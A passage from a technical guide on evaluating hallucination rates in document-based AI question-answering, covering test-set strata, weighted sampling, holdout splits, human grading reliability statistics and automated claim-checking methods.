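When van Elburg and colleagues varied only the retrieval settings, the rankings from generated and human-written questions mostly agreed. The average τ was 0.84 when they scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer and 0.67 when they scored them by similarity of meaning. When they compared five models with retrieval fixed, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes close to reversed. This happened even with automatic faithfulness scores, which don't use a reference answer. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific than the human ones, and that questions written by GPT-4o may have favored GPT-4o. With only four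 or five systems per ranking, they didn't test for statistical significance.

The experiments did not vary the prompt template, so it remains unclear whether testing with generated questions would identify the best one. Changing the template affects how the model uses the retrieved passages, so it is more like changing the model than changing the retrieval settings. However, two templates for the same model probably produce more similar writing than two models do. A reasonable compromise is to use generated questions to eliminate templates that fail badly and real questions to choose among the rest.

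### The kinds of question a set needs

Statisticians call a group of similar items within a sample a stratum. A test set for a document-based service needs at least these:

| Stratum | Where to get the questions | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Sample real questions and confirm which passage answers each | Answers from the passage |
| Answer missing | Take real questions that no document covers, or remove the page that answers a question | Says that the documents don't cover it |
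| False premise | Take real questions with a mistaken assumption, or change one detail in a question | Points out the mistake |
| Conflicting documents | Look for old and new versions of the same rule | Reports the conflict, or follows a stated rule about which document prevails |
| Long or poor context | Add irrelevant passages, or take away the right one | Answers if the evidence is there and declines if not |

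A question can be answerable from the whole collection but not from the few passages the model receives. Someone has to check, for each question, whether a careful reader could answer it from those passages alone. If so, the context is sufficient, and an unsupported claim means that the model misread or embellished the text. Otherwise, the model should have declined to answer. A better instruction in the prompt template may fix a failure to decline, but a missing passage has to be fixed in the retrieval system.

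Retrieval may often return insufficient context. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 157 of the 322 student questions (49%) to a single page, because the questions were ambiguous or needed live data or personal details. The best system put the right page in the top five for 90 of the other 165 (54.5%), so the chatbot would have received a page known to contain the answer for about 28% of all the questions. The share with sufficient context could be higher, since several pages together may answer a question that no single page does. Van Elburg and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. The top-ranked passage was usually enough for a generated question, but for most sets of human questions the system that retrieved only one passage did consistently worse.

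A team can test the effect of context by asking each question three times: with only the passage that contains the answer, with that passage among nine irrelevant ones, and with only the nine irrelevant ones. Because the question stays the same, systematic differences in the results come from the context.

Each question with a false premise also needs a matching question whose premise is true. If the library allows one renewal, "Can I make my second renewal online?" has a false premise, and "Can I make my renewal online?" is the matching question. The medical experiment with invented laboratory tests had no such matching questions.

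Before grading starts, the evaluators need to decide how to treat conflicting documents. If the library's help page gives the late charge as 20 pence and a newer notice gives it as 30, each answer agrees with one document and contradicts the other. Without a rule for such cases, graders will probably disagree.

### Why unanswerable questions need controls

promptfoo, a tool for testing prompts, has an example in its own documentation that shows how a test made up of one stratum can mislead. In promptfoo's *How to Measure and Prevent LLM Hallucinations*, two prompts face 150 "hallucination-prone" questions from a public dataset called HaluEval. The model passes a question if it says that it is uncertain or unable to answer, and a second model does the grading. The basic prompt passes 55% of the time. A tuned prompt, which lists the model's limitations and tells it to begin with "Unsure" if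 it isn't confident, passes 94% of the time.

The gain of 39 percentage points shows that the model follows the instruction, but not that it hallucinates less in general, because a prompt that produced "Unsure" every time would score 100%. HaluEval also includes questions with known correct answers, and a model that answered one of these correctly would fail that question.

To interpret the gain, the team needs to run both prompts on answerable questions as well. In an invented continuation, the basic prompt declines 2% of the answerable questions, and the tuned prompt declines either 4% or 60% of them:

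| Prompt | Declines unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55% | 2% | 53 points |
| Tuned, good outcome | 94% | 4% | 90 points |
| Tuned, bad outcome | 94% | 60% | 34 points |

In the bad outcome, the tuned prompt scores the same 94% on promptfoo's test but is worse than the basic prompt at separating the questions it should answer from those it shouldn't. The controls should resemble the unanswerable questions in topic and length. Otherwise the model might appear to recognize unanswerable questions when it is only declining long ones, for example.

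### Testing more of the rare questions

A random sample contains few questions from rare strata. If 2% of a service's questions have a false premise, a random sample of 400 will include about 8, which is too few to compare two templates. The team can instead take more questions from the rare strata and correct for it afterwards. Let *W_s* be the share of real traffic in stratum *s*, and *r_s* the share of tested questions in that stratum whose answers contain an unsupported claim. The overall rate is then

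Σ *W_s* × *r_s*

For example, a team sorts last month's 10,000 questions into four strata and tests a random sample from each (the figures are invented):

| Stratum | Questions in the log | *W_s* | Tested | Bad answers | *r_s* | *W_s* × *r_s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 9,000 | 0.90 | 160 | 4 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Answer missing | 700 | 0.07 | 80 | 12 | 15% | 1.05% |
| False premise | 200 | 0.02 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 0.60% |
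| Conflicting documents | 100 | 0.01 | 80 | 16 | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.00 | 400 | 56 | | 4.1% |

Without the weights, the rate would be 56 out of 400, or 14%, more than three times the weighted rate. The weighted calculation is equivalent to the earlier formula, since each tested answerable question represents about 56 real ones and each false-premise question represents 2.5. If a grader later decides that a question belongs in a different stratum, the question should keep the weight of the stratum it was sampled from.

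The 4.1% is a rate per question asked. To get the rate per answer, the team divides it by the weighted share of questions the model attempted. If the model attempted 95% of the answerable questions, 40% of those with missing answers, 90% of those with false premises and 95% of those with conflicting documents, the weighted share is 91%, and the rate per answer is 4.1% / 91%, or 4.5%.

Oversampling has a price. The variance of the weighted rate is roughly

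Σ *W_s*² × *r_s*(1 − *r_s*) / *n_s*

where *n_s* is the number of questions tested in the stratum. Here the answerable stratum contributes over 90% of the variance, because it makes up most of the traffic but only 160 of the tests. The 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 6.4%, while a plain random sample of 400 with the same rate would give about 2.2% to 6.0%. The team has given up a little precision on the overall rate to learn much more about the rare strata.

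Weighting works only if both the traffic shares and the test questions come from real traffic. A team without logs has to guess the shares, and should report the result for more than one guess. For example, if false premises made up 6% of traffic and answerable questions 86%, the same test results would give an overall rate of 5.2%. If an expert invented the 80 false-premise questions, the 30% failure rate applies only to questions like those. Users' real mistakes may be easier or harder for the model to spot, and multiplying by 0.02 does not correct for that difference.

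### Keeping questions back for the final estimate

Someone who edits a template after reading its failures will usually fix those failures, including some that were specific to those questions. The rate of unsupported claims on those questions then understates the rate on new ones. The team therefore writes and compares templates on a development set, and runs the chosen template once on the holdout set. Choosing the best of many templates on one set of questions also tends to understate the chosen template's rate, as a later section explains.

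Recent official guidance includes a version of this split. In January 2026, NIST published a draft for public comment, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, built on the draft in July. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends using 2 to 5 questions for initial exploration, then splitting the rest, with 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. It calls tuning on the final questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

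NAAIMES wrote this guidance for people running existing tests of what models can do, and describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. They work less well for measuring a hallucination rate, because the held-back set can be too small to give a precise estimate. A team with 400 questions would hold back about 100, and if 5 of those answers were bad, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 11%. If the main purpose of the test is to measure the final rate, it makes sense to hold back at least half the questions, splitting each stratum so that both sets contain every kind of question. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method for organizations that need to design their own tests.

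Holdout questions can leak into development even if nobody opens the file. Van Elburg and colleagues generated five questions from each document in most of their collections. If a team split such a set at random, many holdout questions would have near-copies in the development set. Questions generated from the same passage should stay on the same side of the split, as should paraphrases of a question and its three versions with different contexts. Worked examples inside the template must come from the development set. Past failures should also go in the development set, because the team has probably already changed the template to fix them.

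Splitting by document is riskier for real questions. The academic calendar was the source for a quarter of the students' matched questions in Warsaw, and putting them all on one side would give both sets the wrong mix. The deployed chatbot will keep receiving calendar questions, so both sets can fairly contain some. It is better to split real questions by user, or by date with the most recent weeks as the holdout.

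If the team reads the holdout failures and then edits the template, the holdout set has become a development set, and the team needs new questions for the next estimate. The same applies if someone rewrites a help page because a holdout question exposed a gap in it.

### Whether to freeze the documents

Changing the documents during a test can change the grades. If the library corrects its help page from 20 pence to 30, the answer "20 pence" goes from supported to unsupported even though the template is the same. A team comparing templates should therefore save a dated copy of the collection and the retrieved passages, and run every template on the same material.

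The final estimate should use live retrieval on a dated copy of the document collection planned for release, because both search errors and model errors will affect users. As the documents change, the copy goes out of date. The labels do too, because a new page can make an unanswerable question answerable. Someone therefore has to recheck which questions the documents answer before reusing them on a newer copy.

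Some sources can't go into a saved collection. Many of the Warsaw students' questions were about class schedules, and a live timetable lookup may return something different every day. For these questions, the team can save what the lookup returned during the test so that graders can compare the answer with the text the model received.

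## How people grade answers, and how reliable they are

After a team generates answers to its test questions, someone has to decide which claims the sources support. Teams treat these human labels as the gold standard and use them to measure how often an automated judge is wrong. Mistakes in the labels therefore affect everything calculated from them, and trained graders make more mistakes than one might expect.

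### The "according to" test

Much of the method comes from a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". *P* doesn't have to be right, so the test measures faithfulness to the source rather than factuality.

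Graders first have to decide what the statement means in context. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The reply, "he was 25 years old", can't be checked on its own, so the grader reads it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A reader can work out his age from the date of birth and month of release in the source, so the statement counts as supported even though the source doesn't contain the number 25.

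Rashkin and colleagues split the grading into two stages. Graders first read the answer without the source and decided whether they could understand everything in it. Graders who could understand it all then saw the source and decided whether it supported every detail, and a single unsupported detail failed the answer. Hiding the source at first kept graders strict, because people who can see the source tend to use it to work out what a vague sentence means. Five people graded each answer, and the majority decided.

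The nine graders worked full time and had no background in linguistics. They began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items and wrote a justification for every rating. The researchers read the justifications, looked for common misunderstandings and rewrote the instructions. Later the graders collected cases they found hard. The researchers ruled on these and added the recurring ones to the guideline.

*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) kept the two questions but used three raters, and counted an answer as attributable only if at least two said yes. If one rater flagged the item as corrupted and the other two disagreed, the answer was counted as not attributable.

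### Writing a grading protocol

A team first has to choose whether graders will label claims, sentences or whole answers. Labels for individual claims carry the most information, but two graders may divide the same answer into different claims. Sentences are easier to separate. A single label for the whole answer is quickest, but doesn't show which part was wrong. A good compromise is to label sentences and calculate the answer's label from them.

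In TRIVIA+, their benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions with supplied documents, Chen and colleagues gave each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. In their worked example, an article says that the Battle of Gettysburg had the most casualties of the war but gives no number. The model's answer has three sentences, and the middle one mentions "over 50,000 casualties". The other two are supported, but the answer as a whole counts as unfaithful.

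The strictest-label rule also magnifies graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of supported sentences, and the mistakes are independent, an answer of ten supported sentences has an 18% chance of wrongly failing (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The written guideline matters most for cases on which sensible people would differ. These are some of the rulings in the TRIVIA+ guideline:

| Answer and article | Label | Reason |
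|---|---|---|
| The answer says a company handles fulfillment logistics; the article says it will pick, pack and ship products | Supported | A paraphrase is enough |
| The answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar; the article only calls him Docter | Not Mentioned | Facts about particular people must come from the article |
| The answer gives a share price for August 8; the article with that price is dated August 1 | Contradicted | The date stamp settles what "today" means |
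| The answer repeats a well-known error that is in the article | Supported | The grader compares the answer with the article only |

Graders could look up general terms online, but not specific events, dates or people. When two labels seemed equally good, they chose the stricter one.

The annotators in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) used a different rule. They judged factual correctness, and did not penalize a detail missing from the reference if they could verify it. Docter's job title would pass under that rule. Graders who haven't been told which rule to use will probably mix the two.

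Graders shouldn't know which template wrote an answer, since someone who worked on the new prompt may read its answers more generously. The team can shuffle answers from all the templates together and remove headings or other formatting that reveals the template. This won't always work, because graders will soon recognize a template that makes the model begin with "Unsure". Graders also shouldn't see the automated judge's verdict before they give their own.

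Two people should grade each answer independently, and the team should calculate how often the two agree before they discuss their grades. A third person then settles the disagreements. It is best if graders rate the severity of a mistake separately, after deciding whether the claim is supported, because otherwise a grader who thinks a mistake is harmless may be tempted to call it supported.

### Grading 450 clinical notes

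Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) applied a protocol of this kind on a large scale in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They studied software that used GPT-4 at temperature zero to write clinical notes from consultation transcripts. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts and usually with a different prompt or workflow. Most of the transcripts came from a public set of mock consultations.

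The researchers recruited 50 doctors as graders and paid them £5 each per note. Early graders were taught individually, and later ones took a short online course and had to pass a quiz. Two doctors checked every sentence of a note against the transcript and labeled it a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. They gave a written reason for each error and called it "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The grading software, CREOLA, highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician decided.

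| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The two percentages have different denominators, so the per-note figures are easier to compare. They suggest that a team grading only unsupported claims would have missed most of the serious errors. Studies seldom examine severity this closely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analyzed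 the risk to patients.

The 1.47% is not the rate of any one configuration. A single experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The 450 notes also seem to include 25 that doctors wrote for comparison, since 18 experiments of 25 notes make 450 and one of the 18 tested doctors' notes. The comparisons between experiments are more useful:

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
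|---|---|---|---|
| New note template and more detailed style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | Major: 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note (3 to 5) | Major: 4 to 25; minor: 5 to 29 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Style rules and fixed headings added to a prompt for structured output (6 to 11) | All: 4 to 3 | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

Extracting facts before writing the note increased hallucinations from 9 to 54, a rise too large to put down to chance. This may be because the model lost the context of each fact when it wrote the note from a list.

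The reported improvements in hallucinations are much less certain. The paper describes a 75% reduction in major hallucinations from experiment 3 to experiment 8, but that is a drop from 4 errors in one batch of 25 notes to 1 in the other. If the two prompts were equally good, five errors would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. The fall in omissions is better supported, but several parts of the prompt changed at once, so it's unclear which of them helped. Both prompts told the model not to add anything that wasn't in the transcript.

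According to the paper's abstract, the refined prompts brought major errors below the rates previously reported for human note-taking. The human figures come from an earlier study and are 1 error and 4 omissions per note, but as quoted they are not limited to major errors. When minor omissions are counted too, the notes in experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions each, only slightly fewer than the human figure, and those in experiment 11 had 2.2. For a fairer comparison, Asgari and colleagues also had members of their own clinical team write notes from transcripts and graded them in the same way. These notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so neither set was clearly better.

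All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells software for clinical documentation. The paper discloses this but declares no competing interests. *CREOLA*, a page on the company's website, promotes the study as part of its safety work. The senior clinicians who had the final say on disputed labels were also on the company's team. This doesn't mean the labels are wrong, but a team in the same position could ask an outsider to settle disputes. The main paper also doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed, so readers can't tell how many of the 191 hallucinations depended on a senior clinician's ruling.

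### How often trained graders are right

Chen and colleagues measured their graders' accuracy. They trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds, audited their work and gave detailed feedback. After that, an individual grader was right about 77% of the time. When two graders agreed on a label, it was right 89% of the time.

These figures come from difficult material. The documents averaged about 9,300 characters, and the researchers had picked answers that looked likely to contain hallucinations. Graders checking short answers against a help page should do better.

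The 89% suggests that graders share some of their mistakes. If two graders had only two labels and erred independently, they would agree on the right label 59% of the time (0.77²) and on the wrong one 5% of the time (0.23²), so 92% of the labels they agreed on would be right. The real annotators had four labels, which should make shared mistakes even rarer, yet the measured figure was lower, probably because some sentences mislead most people who read them.

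For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues had two annotators label each answer. If the two disagreed, two more labeled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers then removed several weak annotators, using the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method that estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement with the others. Three of the remaining annotators labeled each answer in the rest of the data.

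Adding more graders only when the first two disagree saves money, but it never corrects a mistake that both of them make. If both miss the same unsupported claim, the answer passes without further review. A team using this method should also send a random sample of the answers the first two agreed on to a third grader.

### Agreement when errors are rare

Most teams don't know the right labels, so they can't measure accuracy directly. They measure agreement between graders, usually with a statistic that allows for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two graders, is

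κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two graders each fail 5 of 100 answers:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 92 | 3 |
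| Grader A fails | 3 | 2 |

They agree on 94 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.94. By chance they would both pass 0.95 × 0.95 of the answers and both fail 0.05 × 0.05, so *p*ₑ is 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. If each grader had failed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 94, *p*ₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.88. With the same number of disagreements, kappa is less than half as high when failures are rare.

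Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when annotators agree on nearly every label. In *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for testing retrieval systems, two annotators agreed on 95.4% of 131 faithfulness labels, but kappa was only 0.60. On another measure, one annotator passed all 30 statements and the other passed 29. Kappa was exactly 0, because when one annotator passes everything, 29 agreements out of 30 are no more than chance would produce.

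Krippendorff's alpha works on a similar principle but can handle more than two graders and numerical scales. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the question-answering system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which serves real users. Three people scored 100 of its responses from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.50 for the relevance of the answer and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved documents, but only 0.01 for faithfulness, where the average score was 4.78.

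Hussain and Nielbo attribute the alpha of 0.01 to the narrow range of scores, not to genuine disagreement. They are right that near-uniform scores shrink *D*ₑ, so a few disagreements can bring alpha close to zero. But they overstate the effect when they say that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero. Suppose three graders each fail exactly one of the same 100 answers and pass the rest. If all three fail the same answer, alpha is 1. If each fails a different answer, alpha is about −0.01, although all three agree on the other 97 answers.

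An alpha of 0.01 is therefore compatible with the encyclopedia's answers being mostly faithful, as the high average suggests. It also means the annotators showed almost no agreement about which answers were less faithful. That would be a problem for anyone using the labels to test a judge, since the test depends on knowing which answers are bad.

Some researchers report a statistic called AC1, which is less sensitive than kappa to rare categories. For the ragR labels with a kappa of 0.60, AC1 was 0.95, and for the 100 invented answers above it would be 0.93. A high AC1 can also be misleading, because it mostly reflects the many answers that everyone passes. In the invented example, both graders failed only 2 of the 8 answers that at least one of them failed. The clearest report gives the whole two-by-two table, so readers can calculate whichever statistic they want.

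Low agreement can come from unclear instructions as well as from rare errors. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), 31 Belgian clinicians graded the same 30 summaries. Hallucinations made up about 3% of their content ratings, and Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two graders, was 0.24 for that label. Agreement was low partly because graders interpreted an instruction in the prompt, "show temporary medication", in different ways. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but missing from the discharge list, and the model called it "unchanged". Only some graders considered this a hallucination. A rule in the grading guideline could have settled the question, which adding more graders would not have done.

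Annotators can agree very closely when the task is simple. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reports kappas between 0.94 and 0.98 for two annotators who compared models' responses with verified answers. Comparing a response with a known answer is much easier than searching a long document for support.

### Labels that models proposed first

People overlook things in long documents, so a team might ask a model to flag possible errors before people decide. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tried this on existing human labels in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* They used two sets of news summaries that experts had already labeled, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each checked every summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported phrase they found. A summary became a candidate for review unless both models agreed with the original label.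 Two people reviewed all 41 candidates in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

When both models' labels differed from the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models' labels in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. The share of summaries labeled as hallucinated rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. Before any discussion, the two reviewers agreed on 88% of the cases in QAGS-C and 83% in SummEval.

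The models probably found some errors that the experts had missed, but the study's design favored the models in several ways. The reviewers, two of the paper's authors, could see the models' reasons, and a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. They had no written guideline, so they relied on their own ideas of what a hallucination is. If they still disagreed after discussion, five votes decided the label, and two of those came from the models. Nobody reviewed summaries where both models agreed with the original label, so any error that all three had missed stayed in the data. The new SummEval figures for agreement and accuracy are partly estimates, because Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 cases they didn't review would have turned out like the 100 they did.

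A team can get most of the benefit of a model's help with less risk of bias. Graders first label the answers on their own. A model then suggests errors they may have missed, and a different person reviews those suggestions together with a random sample of answers in which the model found no errors. The reviewer checks each quoted phrase against the source before reading the model's reason for flagging it.

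### How many graders to use

Adding graders helps, but it can't make up for graders who are often wrong. The table below assumes that 5% of answers are truly unsupported, that graders err independently, and that they are equally accurate on supported and unsupported answers.

| Accuracy of each grader | Number of graders | Accuracy of the majority | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 1 | 77% | 25.7% |
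| 77% | 3 | 87% | 17.1% |
| 77% | 5 | 92% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 1 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 3 | 99% | 5.7% |

If a single grader is 77% accurate, most of the answers they fail are fine, because there are 19 good answers for every bad one and the grader fails 23% of the good ones. Five such graders still produce a worse estimate than one who is 95% accurate. Real graders share some mistakes, so extra votes would help less than they do in the table. It usually makes sense to pay for the guideline, training and a pilot before a third or fourth opinion on every answer.

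The Belgian study offers another way to look at this. Across all its questions, including simple ones about layout, the median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36, but a different measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, was 0.945. The study explains the gap by the large number of questions to which nearly everyone answered yes. A simpler explanation may be that the higher figure describes the average of all 31 clinicians. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability

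*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.36 and *k* = 31, this gives 0.946, almost exactly the reported figure. The result would be 0.63 with three graders and 0.74 with five. So the average of a large panel can be reliable even when its members often disagree, but few teams can afford 31 clinicians.

For most teams, a sensible minimum is two independent graders per answer and a third for disagreements. Grading all 450 clinical notes twice at £5 per grading would have cost £4,500, not counting the senior clinicians' time. If that is too much, the team can double-grade only some of the answers. A small random sample may contain too few bad answers to show whether graders agree on them, so the team should add answers that someone has already flagged and weight the results as it would for any oversampled stratum. The second grader shouldn't know which answers were flagged.

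## How automated checkers decide whether a claim is supported

Comparing five templates on 400 questions produces 2,000 answers, and an automated judge usually has to label most of them. Judges differ in what text they read and how finely they divide an answer, so two judges can give different rates of unsupported claims for the same answers even if neither makes an obvious mistake.

### Splitting an answer into claims

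One common design splits the answer into claims and checks each one separately. FActScore, a method from 2023 for checking biographies against Wikipedia, made it well known. Its score for an answer is

supported claims / all claims

FActScore and the faithfulness score in RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for testing retrieval systems, are both the fraction of claims that a source supports. FActScore compares the claims with Wikipedia, so it measures factuality only as far as Wikipedia is right. The RAGAS score measures faithfulness because it compares the claims with the passages the model received. The claim-level hallucination rate is one minus either score.

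Automated checking takes two steps, which can use different models or the same one. In the first, a model writes out the answer's claims as separate sentences. In the second, a model reads each claim with some source text and decides whether the text supports it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to extract claims from long answers, retrieved ten 100-word passages about the subject as evidence, and used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to judge the claims.

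Suppose the library's chatbot receives three passages:

- A: "Members may keep a book for three weeks and renew it once."
- B: "Each renewal adds three weeks to the loan."
- C: "DVDs are due back after one week. DVDs cannot be renewed."

It answers: "You can keep a book for three weeks and renew it once, so you could have it for six weeks in all. A DVD is due back after ten days. It can't be renewed."

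| Extracted claim | Correct label | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A member can keep a book for three weeks | Supported by A | |
| A member can renew a book once | Supported by A | |
| A member could have a book for six weeks in all | Supported by A and B together | Neither passage is enough alone |
| A DVD is due back after ten days | Unsupported (C contradicts it) | |
| It can't be renewed | Supported by C | If "it" means a book, A contradicts the claim |

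One of the five claims is unsupported, so the correct rate is 20%. A judge that checks one passage at a time and also misreads "it" would mark three as unsupported, giving a rate of 60%.

Pronouns with no clear referent are the easier mistake to prevent, because the team can tell the extraction model to replace pronouns with the names they stand for. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has its extraction model keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". That model sees only the answer, so the source can't influence how it words the claims. Rashkin and colleagues at first hid the source from human graders for a similar reason.

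Claims are harder to check when the evidence is spread across several passages. A model that reads a long source whole may miss a small contradiction, but one that reads it in pieces may never see all the evidence together. Yu and colleagues use both methods, starting with a judge that checks each claim against short, overlapping groups of sentences. The program marks the claim as contradicted if any group contradicts it, supported if at least one group supports it and none contradicts it, and absent otherwise. The judge then reads the whole source and decides again, using the first result only as a hint about where to look.

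In their worked example, a chatbot says that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. The evidence is spread over three sentences, and no group contains all three, so the first pass marks the claim as absent. The second pass corrects the label to supported. It can also correct a false contradiction, which might arise in the library example if the judge compared the three-week book loan with the one-week DVD loan.

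When a judge reads the source only in pieces and accepts a claim if any piece supports it, each extra piece adds another chance of a mistaken pass. If the judge wrongly finds support in 1% of irrelevant pieces, and its mistakes are independent, an unsupported claim checked against 20 pieces has an 18% chance of passing (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Programs also differ in how they combine answers. FActScore and RAGAS compute a score for each answer and average the scores. If one answer has 2 claims, one of them unsupported, and another has 18 claims, all supported, the average of their unsupported-claim rates is 25%. Pooling the claims gives 1 unsupported claim in 20, or 5%. The pooled figure is the claim-level rate used in the earlier sections.

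### What the extraction rules leave out

The measured rate of unsupported claims depends partly on what the extraction model counts as a claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes the full instructions for one such model, with an example that splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, including separate ones for "politician" and "attorney". If the answer had given the wrong dates for his presidency, one claim in six would be wrong, compared with one sentence in two.

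OpenAI also tells the model to ignore fiction, list a repeated claim only once, and leave out claims about subjects unrelated to the question. The repetition rule matters when a team compares templates. If a template asks for a closing summary, and the summary repeats the four supported claims from the library answer, counting every repetition lowers the rate of unsupported claims from 1 in 5 to 1 in 9. The relevance rule could hide a template's tendency to produce asides, which may be where the model makes things up.

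Checkers also need rules for advice, hedges, common knowledge and abstentions. Suppose the library's chatbot replies: "The documents don't give Sunday opening hours. A book loan lasts three weeks, and you can renew it once. You may be able to renew by phone. Try to renew a few days early. Late books keep other readers waiting." The library's documents contain the loan period and the renewal limit but nothing about phones, early renewal or other readers.

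| What the judge counts | Claims | Unsupported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements about loans | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Those, plus the hedged statement about phones | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Those, plus the advice and the common knowledge | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| All of those and the abstention, if the judge passes it | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All of those and the abstention, if the judge fails it | 6 | 4 | 67% |

The error in the last row can happen because no passage states that the Sunday hours are missing. A judge that looks for a supporting sentence won't find one, so it may mark a good abstention as unsupported. When the model under test has no web access, OpenAI guards against a similar mistake by telling its judge to ignore any statement by the model that no reliable information is available online.

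For a service that answers from documents, it is reasonable to count hedged statements as claims and keep the hedge. Without the hedge, "You may be able to renew by phone" becomes the stronger claim that members can renew by phone. Advice should count when it depends on a fact the user could act on, such as a dose or a deadline. Common knowledge can be counted or left out, but the judge and the human graders need the same rule, or they will disagree even when both apply their instructions correctly.

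A reply that only declines to answer may contain no claims, so its score would be zero divided by zero. FActScore leaves such replies out of its average. Other software might record a zero, a perfect score or an error, so the team should check what its tool does.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. When used to check answers, it estimates whether the answer, or a single claim in it, follows from the source. HHEM, a classifier of this kind from the retrieval software company Vectara, returns a number from 0 to 1, where higher numbers mean stronger support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes Vectara's public leaderboard of models' hallucination rates, which has used HHEM since 2023.

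The team has to choose a threshold to turn the scores into a rate. Suppose ten answers score 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 fails two of them, 0.7 fails four and 0.9 fails six, so the rate of unsupported answers is 20%, 40% or 60%. The team should choose the threshold using answers that people have labeled, and should fix it before comparing templates. The average score can't replace the rate, because a score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean that 88% of such answers are supported.

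Long sources and long answers can both cause errors. Some classifiers accept only a few hundred tokens and ignore the rest, which may include the sentence that supports a claim. Splitting the source avoids the cutoff, but a claim that depends on two passages may then look unsupported. In a long answer, a single invented detail may barely lower the overall score. The team can score each sentence separately and use the lowest score, but a sentence with an unclear pronoun may then score badly.

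The score also doesn't show what is wrong with the answer. Yu and colleagues give the example of an answer that makes five claims about a free trial. A whole-answer detector scores it 0.32 and labels it hallucinated, but two of the claims are supported, two contradict the source and one is absent from it. Someone trying to fix the template would need to know which claims are which.

### A language model with a rubric

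A general language model can also judge a whole answer in one call, given the source, question, answer and a set of rules. The rules can be very short. *POaaS* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the prompts of small models, has GPT-5 label each answer "hallucinated" or "not_hallucinated" without explanation. Under its instructions, GPT-5 must fail any answer that adds facts the evidence contradicts or doesn't support.

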